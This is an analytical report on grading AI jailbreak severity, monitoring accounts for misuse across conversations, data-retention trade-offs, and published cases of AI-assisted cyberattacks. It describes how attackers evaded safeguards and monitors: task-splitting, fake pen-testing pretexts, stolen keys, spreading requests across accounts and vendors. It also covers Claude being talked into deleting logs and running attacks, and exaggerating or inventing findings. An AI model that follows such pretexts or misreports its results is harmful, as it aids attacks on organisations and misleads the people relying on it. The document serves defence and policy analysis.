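Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a new and dangerous flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't quickly repair the safeguards, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule against lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to argue down a bad score. But the developer can still choose a low score for capability gain, which is the most consequential judgement and often the most disputed.

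If Anthropic's comparison is right and weaker models could produce everything in the report, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably rate much higher because they were broad and unlocked long exploit-development tasks. They would score low on discoverability, though, because experts found them with privileged access and reported them privately. If one leaked, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum.

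Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one criminals are already using against power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

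A jailbreak that works on only one kind of task might deserve a faster response than its breadth score suggests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains. In cybersecurity, one reliable exploit for common software can be enough to attack thousands of organisations. Anthropic's scale accounts for this mainly by letting assessors raise the level at their discretion.

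### Log4Shell at two points in time

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the rating depends on what existing tools can do. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated severe. The same jailbreak with the same output is rated CJS-0 today, because existing tools can already find the flaw, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth even in December 2021, which would lower its total. But assessors can raise the level for flaws that are new, dangerous and present in a great deal of software, as Log4Shell was then. They could rate the jailbreak critical despite its narrowness, though a few years later the same jailbreak would get a zero under the rules.

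The example compares a time when nobody else could find the flaw with one when everyone can, but the most difficult ratings would fall between the two. Soon after a flaw becomes public, a jailbreak that only gets the model to find it adds nothing, but one that gets the model to write a reliable exploit could still help an attacker reach unpatched machines. That help would shrink as other exploits appeared and more owners updated their software. Two assessors could therefore correctly give the same jailbreak different scores a week apart, so a rating is hard to interpret without its date.

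Assessors also need to know what other tools can do, which the example assumes. For a newly found flaw, they would have to give other models the same task. One model might find the flaw on every attempt and another only once in fifty, and the comparison should reflect this because attackers pay for each attempt. Anthropic's June comparison lists which models could reproduce the Amazon results, but not how many attempts or how much prompting each needed.

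### Open-weight models as the attacker's alternative

Open-weight models are the most important part of the baseline because users can keep their copies even after the developer withdraws the model. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and no outside classifier runs unless they install one. The baseline therefore depends on what such a model can do without safeguards, not on how often the released version refuses.

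The open-weight model Kimi K2.7, which Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* identifies as open-source, found the same vulnerabilities as in Amazon's report and produced the exploit demonstration. This supports Anthropic's argument more strongly than GPT-5.5's result does, because OpenAI can tighten GPT-5.5's safeguards or withdraw the model.

On harder tasks, open-weight models have been further behind. On ExploitBench in May, Kimi K2.6 never got past triggering a flaw, while Mythos Preview completed exploits for 18 flaws. A jailbreak that let Fable 5 finish such an exploit would have given its user much more capability than the open-weight models in that comparison.

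The gap between open-weight and closed models may close quickly. On the AI Security Institute's shorter cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. If that lag held for every task, a jailbreak that unlocked a new ability in June could score zero for capability gain by October, even if nobody had repaired it. But the lag might be much greater for long attacks, and even a short lag can leave enough time for a serious attack. A developer that expects the score to fall would have less reason to spend months on a permanent repair.

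Scale AI measured how willing models are to help with their released safeguards in place. In September 2026, it sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight types of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted a violation if an answer gave offensive cyber help specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that an open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

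This is good evidence that switching models would help an attacker who keeps meeting refusals. It also shows large differences among closed models, with one violation rate near 16% and another below 1%. But Scale AI sells red-teaming to AI developers, so it benefits when safeguards look uneven. Each prompt was also tested alone, without a long conversation or agentic work, and the violation rate does not measure whether the code worked. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having cyber experts judge what they build.

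The 44% could also understate how much the open-weight model would help a determined attacker, who could remove its refusals and retry the 56% of prompts that didn't produce a violation. Or it could overstate that help, because a model can comply with a request and still be too weak to help with a difficult attack. The test therefore can't supply the score for capability gain, which depends on how useful the answers are.

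Attackers may not need open weights. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four closed models with combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques, across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of effort on each.

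FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These results measure resistance to basic attacks, and the AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 with more sophisticated ones. But a criminal who is not an expert jailbreaker would have found Grok and Gemini far easier to misuse than GPT-5.6.

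### Whether a moving baseline excuses everyone

If weaker models set the baseline, a developer can point to its most careless competitor and declare a jailbreak of its own model harmless. Suppose three companies each sell a model that jailbreakers can use to find a certain flaw. Each company compares its model with the other two, finds no capability gain and rates the jailbreak zero. All three companies have followed the rules, but attackers keep an ability they would lose if all three fixed their safeguards.

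The baseline also tends only to rise. New models and tools raise it, and an open-weight model keeps it high permanently. Developers therefore become responsible for less over time, even as attackers become more capable. A company could even benefit from a competitor's weak safeguards, since they would lower the severity rating of its own failures. The industry had recognised the problem of choosing a baseline before Fable 5 existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question that might benefit from a common approach.

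Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere mainly burdens legitimate users, as Fable 5's new classifier did. A fixed baseline would also fill the reporting channels with trivial findings, such as a jailbreak that reveals a flaw every scanner detects, which could delay the response to a serious one. Even under a moving baseline, a developer can't excuse failures that expose its model's best abilities, because no competitor offers those yet.

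This reply is convincing when the alternative is an open-weight model. No company can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so there is little point in rating a jailbreak as if one could. The reply is much less convincing when the alternative is another company's closed model, because that company can repair its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access. A scale that treats those models as fixed removes some of the pressure to improve them.

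Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it does not specify whether another company's model counts if it helps only after a jailbreak. A stricter rule would count a competitor's closed model only if it gives the help without one. Under that rule, the jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini would not excuse a similar failure in Fable 5. Amazon's technique would still rate CJS-0, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results. The rule would stop most attempts by developers to excuse their own failures by pointing to each other's, without treating every minor bypass as an emergency.

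Scale AI grades severity by what the user requested and what he would still have to supply after the model's answer, without comparing that answer to what competing models offer. Working code is more serious than an explanation because the user only has to point it at a target, instead of writing it first. A working vulnerability scanner is rated medium if the user asked to check his own code and critical if he named a target. These ratings don't change as other models improve, so they suit a developer tracking its own safeguards. They would be a poor guide to emergency action, because help that anyone can get from a free model could be rated critical.

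### Other scales and who has adopted them

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls Anthropic's earlier draft strikingly similar to the Forum's framework, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. CNAS had proposed another set of four axes during the suspension.

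| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How hard is it to obtain? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
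| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS's axis for depth separates a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that works throughout a long agentic task. This is useful because the second kind can be harder to develop. The AI Security Institute's experts developed a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work with several steps. An assessor using Anthropic's scale could account for this difference under capability gain or ease of weaponisation, but could easily overlook it.

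The Forum scores each axis from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The top score for scope requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Two assessors are more likely to agree on these definitions than on a vaguer one, such as whether a technique works on "many" tasks.

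The Forum also moves its baseline as models improve, but it stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful. It says developers should handle such a jailbreak through their normal policies and security ratings. This partly answers the worry about excuses, because it separates whether a jailbreak needs an urgent response from whether the developer should fix it.

Neither scale gives an outsider control over the rating. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem. It suggests handing the work to an independent security organisation such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The critic helped found that competing system, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak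 was minor at most, but also complains that the company is trying to write rules for the whole industry. Amazon's involvement in the draft is a small safeguard, because its researchers reported the jailbreak that Anthropic considered harmless.

CNAS wants the government to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them against models from across the industry. The agencies could then measure the baseline themselves instead of accepting a developer's comparison. This would also have helped in June, when officials had to judge Amazon's report before anyone had published a comparison.

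Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on one number. The software industry spent years ranking vulnerabilities by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, even though the score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a broader decision process. A single score for a jailbreak has the same problem, because the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know every way its model is used, so customers would have to assess that part of the risk themselves.

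By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any developer other than Anthropic had adopted the CJS scale, or that the US government had agreed to use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had joined the drafting, but that does not commit them to using the scale to rate jailbreaks of their own models. The Forum's framework has broader backing, but it is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

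## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

A severity scale helps only after someone reports a jailbreak. Criminals keep their jailbreaks secret, and some don't need one because they can split an attack into requests that the rules allow. To catch them, developers have to look at the activity of an account, or a group of accounts, over days or weeks.

### Four innocent requests

Imagine a gang preparing to attack a group of hospitals. On Monday, one member asks a model to read the hospitals' job adverts and list the software they mention. On Wednesday, a second member uses another account to ask what changed between two versions of one of those programs. On Friday, a third asks why his script times out when it contacts many servers. A week later, the first member starts a new conversation and asks for a polite email telling staff about a new login page.

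Together, these requests look like preparation for a break-in. But a job seeker, a system administrator, a programmer and an IT department could each have sent one of them, so there is no good reason to block any of them when a classifier checks each one separately.

A simple calculation shows how weak signals add up. Assume that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each slightly suspicious request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. After *n* such requests, the odds that the account is malicious are:

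odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 1.5ⁿ

The probability is about 0.15% after one request, which is far too low to act on, and 77% after 20. But if the gang spreads the 20 requests evenly over four accounts, the probability for each account stays below 1%. These numbers are invented, and real evidence would add up more slowly because requests from one project are not independent.

Other patterns are easier to spot. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Hundreds of variations from the same account look suspicious even though any one of them may look harmless.

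### From a first signal to a ban

Detection starts with the same probes and classifiers that block requests in real time. A score too low to justify a block can still be worth keeping, because a developer could later use such scores to count how often an account has come close to breaking the rules. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

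The next step is to examine many exchanges together. Anthropic says its classifiers look across many requests, and that it needs to correlate data across time and accounts. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from more than one conversation.

A developer can search a large amount of traffic by having a model summarise each conversation and then grouping similar summaries. An unusual number of conversations about the same hospitals would stand out, even if they came from different accounts. Summaries take less computation to compare than full transcripts, but a summary may leave out the server name or version number that connects two conversations. Neither Anthropic's retention policy nor OpenAI's description of its account enforcement explains how the company groups traffic.

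Account information can also link accounts to each other. If the gang's three accounts share a payment card or log in from the same address, the developer can combine the evidence from all of them. OpenAI says only that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's behaviour. A full list would help attackers avoid detection, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the signals include payment details.

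People then investigate some of the flagged accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that reach its risk thresholds for deeper automated review and sometimes manual review. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Human review is important because even when flagged accounts have a 77% probability of misuse, almost one in four is legitimate. An investigator can look for an innocent explanation, such as the user working for a company that tests hospital networks.

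If the investigator finds misuse, the developer can restrict or ban the account. OpenAI confirms that it does both, and Anthropic tells API customers that violations may lead to suspension or termination.

A developer can also share indicators, such as the email addresses, servers and malicious files that the attackers used. Other AI companies can search for the same people, the authorities can investigate, and a hospital can check whether any of those servers has contacted its network. Anthropic publishes some of its findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions Anthropic's September threat report, which described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Public reports help defenders recognise a method of attack, but sharing privately can be faster and include details that a company would not publish.

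### How OpenAI treats higher-risk accounts

OpenAI makes Astra refuse most dual-use requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. It also gives its monitors more context for these users, so they can catch abuse that is not apparent from one exchange.

An account can attract this attention by repeatedly trying to chain exploits or by searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale. If OpenAI sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm, it may also act on dual-use requests that would be acceptable individually. OpenAI does not publish the exact thresholds, which vary between products and change over time.

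A response milder than a ban lets the developer act on weaker evidence. If *p* is the probability that an account is malicious, *B* is the benefit of acting against an attacker and *C* is the cost of acting against a legitimate user, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If banning a malicious account prevents as much harm as banning a legitimate one causes, the developer should ban an account once *p* exceeds 50%. If stricter refusals prevent half as much harm as a ban but cause only a tenth as much to a legitimate user, they are worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 17%. In the earlier calculation, an account would get stricter refusals after 14 suspicious requests and a ban after 18.

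Some higher-risk accounts will belong to legitimate security researchers, who also chain exploits and search for flaws at scale. In its description of the process, OpenAI does not say how many accounts it rates as higher risk, how often those ratings are wrong or how long they last.

### What developers can detect only if they keep data

A developer can't compare requests over time if it deletes them. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Banks, law firms and health companies often want this because their prompts may contain confidential information.

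Real-time classifiers still work without stored data, but the developer can't see patterns that extend over many requests. It also can't search past conversations for other people who used a newly discovered jailbreak.

Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero retention by default for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule now also covers the 5.1 and 5.2 versions. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

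Anthropic expected customers to object. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's warning that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it too. OpenAI did not adopt it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data.

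Anthropic has also given too little justification for choosing 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company argues for keeping data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days in particular. If an attacker spread the 20 suspicious requests evenly over 60 days, a 30-day window would contain only 10 of them, and the probability would reach just 5%. A longer window would catch slower attackers but would also keep more confidential data. Slower attackers also risk the target patching the flaw before they finish.

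In September, Anthropic partly relaxed the rule by giving eligible customers a temporary option to use Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. But the exemption leaves open the gap that the rule was meant to close. Anthropic's announcement of the exemption, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not sufficient. Anthropic knows who these customers are, so the risk is smaller than with anonymous users, but someone could still steal their credentials.

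OpenAI's default is similar to Anthropic's. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. Unlike Anthropic, it offers eligible customers zero retention even with its most advanced models. Until recently, OpenAI's safety systems could check these customers' interactions only one at a time.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing to close that gap. Automated systems look for patterns in content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share the content and appeal. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an option for zero-retention customers.

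OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it must first tell the customer in writing. This notice is reasonable if someone has stolen the customer's key, but if the customer is the attacker, it warns them to stop or move elsewhere.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

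Anthropic addresses the same problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer sets up storage for prompts and responses in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies. Metz reports that the customer must still keep the data for 30 days.

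Anthropic's software then searches the stored data for patterns, including signs of offensive cyber work and stolen credentials. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so the data never leaves the provider's environment. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how much past traffic the software analyzes at once, which determines how well an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out requests.

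When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only alerts sent to the customer. But Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but no access to the related data. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

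| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who gets alerts | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | Approved reviewers |
| EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer, with limited information to Anthropic | Customer's security team |
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers, in certain cases |
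| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Infrastructure the customer controls | Customer, with category and severity to OpenAI | Customer |

The customer's access is less direct than the table suggests. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. They presumably need a separate tool or their own logs to see what a flagged conversation contained. Exame also reports that EFS covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically cover data stored by other features, such as uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

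Giving the alerts to the customer is useful because a bank's security team, for example, can find out whether a colleague was authorised to test a server. A classifier can't establish this, and an Anthropic employee would struggle to check it. The team also has a strong incentive to respond if someone has stolen the bank's key or one of the bank's agents has started breaking into internal systems.

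The arrangement is weaker if the person misusing the model is on the security team, or if the team has no time to investigate. Anthropic would know that its software had raised an alert but would have to rely on the customer's account of what happened. An attack that uses keys stolen from several companies could also be harder to detect, because each company would store only part of the evidence. Anthropic could compare the limited information it receives from different customers, but its announcement does not say whether it does.

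### How much this monitoring catches

Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing gives a detection rate, a false positive rate or the usual time between the first suspicious request and an alert. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the public beta, but gives no results from those trials. OpenAI reported a figure of 80.6% for GPT-5.6's monitor, but it does not measure how often the monitor finds malicious accounts.

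OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity, but this target applies only to the company's own training and test runs. A similar target for customers' accounts would not cover the time before the system flagged anything, which could be most of the delay if an attacker worked slowly.

A developer could test its investigators by hiring people to imitate attackers from ordinary accounts, without telling the investigators. The developer would know how many accounts took part and when each began, so it could report what share the investigators found and how long they took. This would be more informative than counting bans, which leaves out the attackers nobody noticed.

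### Where attackers can still hide

Misuse can be harder to trace when customers use a model through a company other than its developer. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. An attacker who uses both services leaves evidence in two systems. Anthropic requires verified cyber users on Google's platform to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use, which suggests that Anthropic sees less of other customers' traffic there.

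Apps built on a model create a similar problem, because thousands of people may use the model through the app maker's single account. Anthropic and OpenAI let app makers attach an identifier for each user but do not require it. Anthropic asks app makers to hash these identifiers into codes that don't reveal who the user is but still let it connect one person's requests within an app. Without them, the evidence against one user is mixed with everyone else's traffic, and banning the account would cut off every user of the app.

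Someone who uses a stolen API key is judged by the owner's clean history. The developer may notice a sudden rise in traffic or an unfamiliar kind of work, but not if it examines each request separately. The theft is hardest to notice when the owner is a security company, because its normal requests resemble an attacker's.

After a ban, an attacker can open a new account, which starts without a risk rating. The developer can connect it to the old one only if something carries over, such as a payment card, a device or a distinctive way of working, and if the developer still has the earlier evidence. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for more than 30 days, but by then it will have deleted any that its systems failed to flag.

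The gang is even harder to detect if it divides the work among several developers' models. If it sends five of its 20 suspicious requests to each of four companies, each company sees a user who is more than 99% likely to be legitimate. The companies could compare account details, but these won't match if the gang uses different names and cards. Comparing the conversations would be more effective, but it would conflict with the privacy promises that EFS and Private Safety Processing are meant to keep. And if the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers for the most suspicious steps, no developer has a record of those steps.

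## What published misuse cases show about detection

Developers have not published detection rates for account monitoring, so the best public evidence of how well it works comes from the misuse cases that they or outsiders have found. These cases show how attackers got past the other safeguards, how long some of them continued, and what they had taken before someone stopped them.

### From short notices to case studies

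In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models for research, translation and simple coding. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published a similar report on misuse of Gemini, which concluded that Gemini made attackers more productive but did not give them new abilities.

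Anthropic began publishing misuse reports in March 2025. That August, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. In November, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic chose to include in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September.

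The reported shift from using models for translation to using them for intrusion is probably real, since capability tests show models improving in the same way. But the reports can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic calls the November 2025 case GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for groups that abuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the case to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

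The attackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

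Anthropic says the attackers had to persuade Claude to take part, but does not describe any particular refusal. Their story about security testing worked until the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The case therefore supports looking at patterns as well as single requests. It also suggests that a more patient group could hide by slowing down, which would remove one of the clearest signals.

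Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. After noticing the campaign, the company spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it identified them. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. There was also evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Banning accounts doesn't remove that access, because the other teams can use a stolen password or a back door without Claude.

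Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers soon complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise (IOCs), traces such as server addresses and malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* names these as the main thing missing from Anthropic's account. The Stack quotes a consultant complaining that defenders did not get "a single IOC". CyberScoop reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf.

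Anthropic had already accepted Beaumont's second point, writing in its report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the new element was how the AI combined them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as "marketing guff", according to Digitpatrox. A company selling AI gains from stories about its model's abilities, but a pure advertisement would probably have left out that the model invented passwords and that a simple lie got past its training.

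The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because an organisation that the group attacked without Anthropic noticing had nothing to search for. Outsiders also can't confirm the number of victims, the link to the Chinese state or the 80–90% estimate. Check Point Research (2026) notes that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity.

Digitpatrox reports that the news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. In the original report, Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations where appropriate. That helps the victims it knew about. Anthropic's September 2026 report is a better response to the criticism because it includes malware names, server addresses or domains for several cases, though it adds none for GTG-1002.

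### A spying campaign that Microsoft also saw

One of those later cases, GTG-20006, is much better supported by outside evidence. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces, embassies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

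The attacker used AI at every stage. Automated workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and managed the accounts the attacker took over. When a security product recognised a piece of the malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected by that product. The attacker also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. Claude wrote code and also ran some commands on victims' systems itself. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case.

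The attacker copied email from at least eight organisations, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but does not say how it discovered the activity or when it banned the accounts.

Microsoft (2026), which tracked the hotel campaign separately, found that the same group had been running AI-assisted operations since February and redirecting Wi-Fi traffic since early May. The security company ReliaQuest publicly described part of the activity on 23 July. Microsoft published its own findings on 31 July and described the break-ins as ongoing. So the group had been using AI for about five months or more, and no AI developer had stopped the campaign.

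This doesn't prove that Anthropic missed the activity for five months, because Microsoft doesn't say which models the group used at which time. Microsoft also thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. One of the companies may have noticed early and alerted the others, or the group may have moved between models as companies closed its accounts.

The two accounts support each other on the facts. Anthropic's list of the attacker's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc. Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and was run from a control panel called CloudSync Console. Microsoft also found a password-stealing script with tidy comments explaining each decision, which it took as a possible sign that AI had helped write the script. The account of GTG-1002 had no comparable confirmation from anyone who had seen that attack from the victims'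 side.

### A month on stolen keys

Another September case, GTG-50029, involved a single politically motivated French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them in spring 2026. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Groups of AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and checked one another's findings. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either.

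The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen material included party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a dark web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement. A ban could not reverse that harm because the data was already public.

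The campaign ran for a month, entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed and switched between them, so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group also used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

These are among the few published figures for how long known misuse lasted. A seven-day expiry limit, like the one for Defense Access, would have cut off any single key much sooner. It would have been less effective against the hacktivist, who had a supply of keys, as well as software for finding more.

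Three weeks is far longer than the attacks took. One ShinyHunters break-in went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a review that finished the next day would have come too late for that victim. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

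In each of the cases described here, the attackers had stolen data before Anthropic banned their accounts and stopped their operations. Press coverage can hide this. NDTV, for example, reports that Anthropic "has blocked efforts by bad actors" to use its models for cyberattacks. "Disrupted" in the reports on these cases means that the developer ended the misuse at some point, not that it prevented the attack.

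### The Mexican breach, which outsiders found

The clearest evidence of missed misuse comes from a case that a security company, rather than an AI developer, made public. In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Its researchers had found a large collection of the attacker's conversations with Claude while looking for publicly exposed traces of attacks.

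Claude's safeguards failed after the attacker changed his approach, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026). He first claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. When he told Claude to delete logs, it objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". He then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed plan to follow. Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

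Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It first thought the campaign had lasted about a month, but according to Live Science, Gambit's fuller report in April extended this to mid-February and counted nine agencies. Among the supposed victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. Gambit published the findings as it announced $61 million in funding, so it stood to gain from the attention. But Anthropic accepted the main point, that the attacker had jailbroken Claude.

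Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the campaign from Gambit, although it does not rule out an earlier alert. If Gambit did find it first, Anthropic's monitoring missed weeks of misuse even though the model had refused a request and described the user as hiding his tracks. That refusal should have been a useful signal, because an account that asks for help deleting logs and then sends thousands of commands to government systems is far more suspicious than one that does only one of these things.

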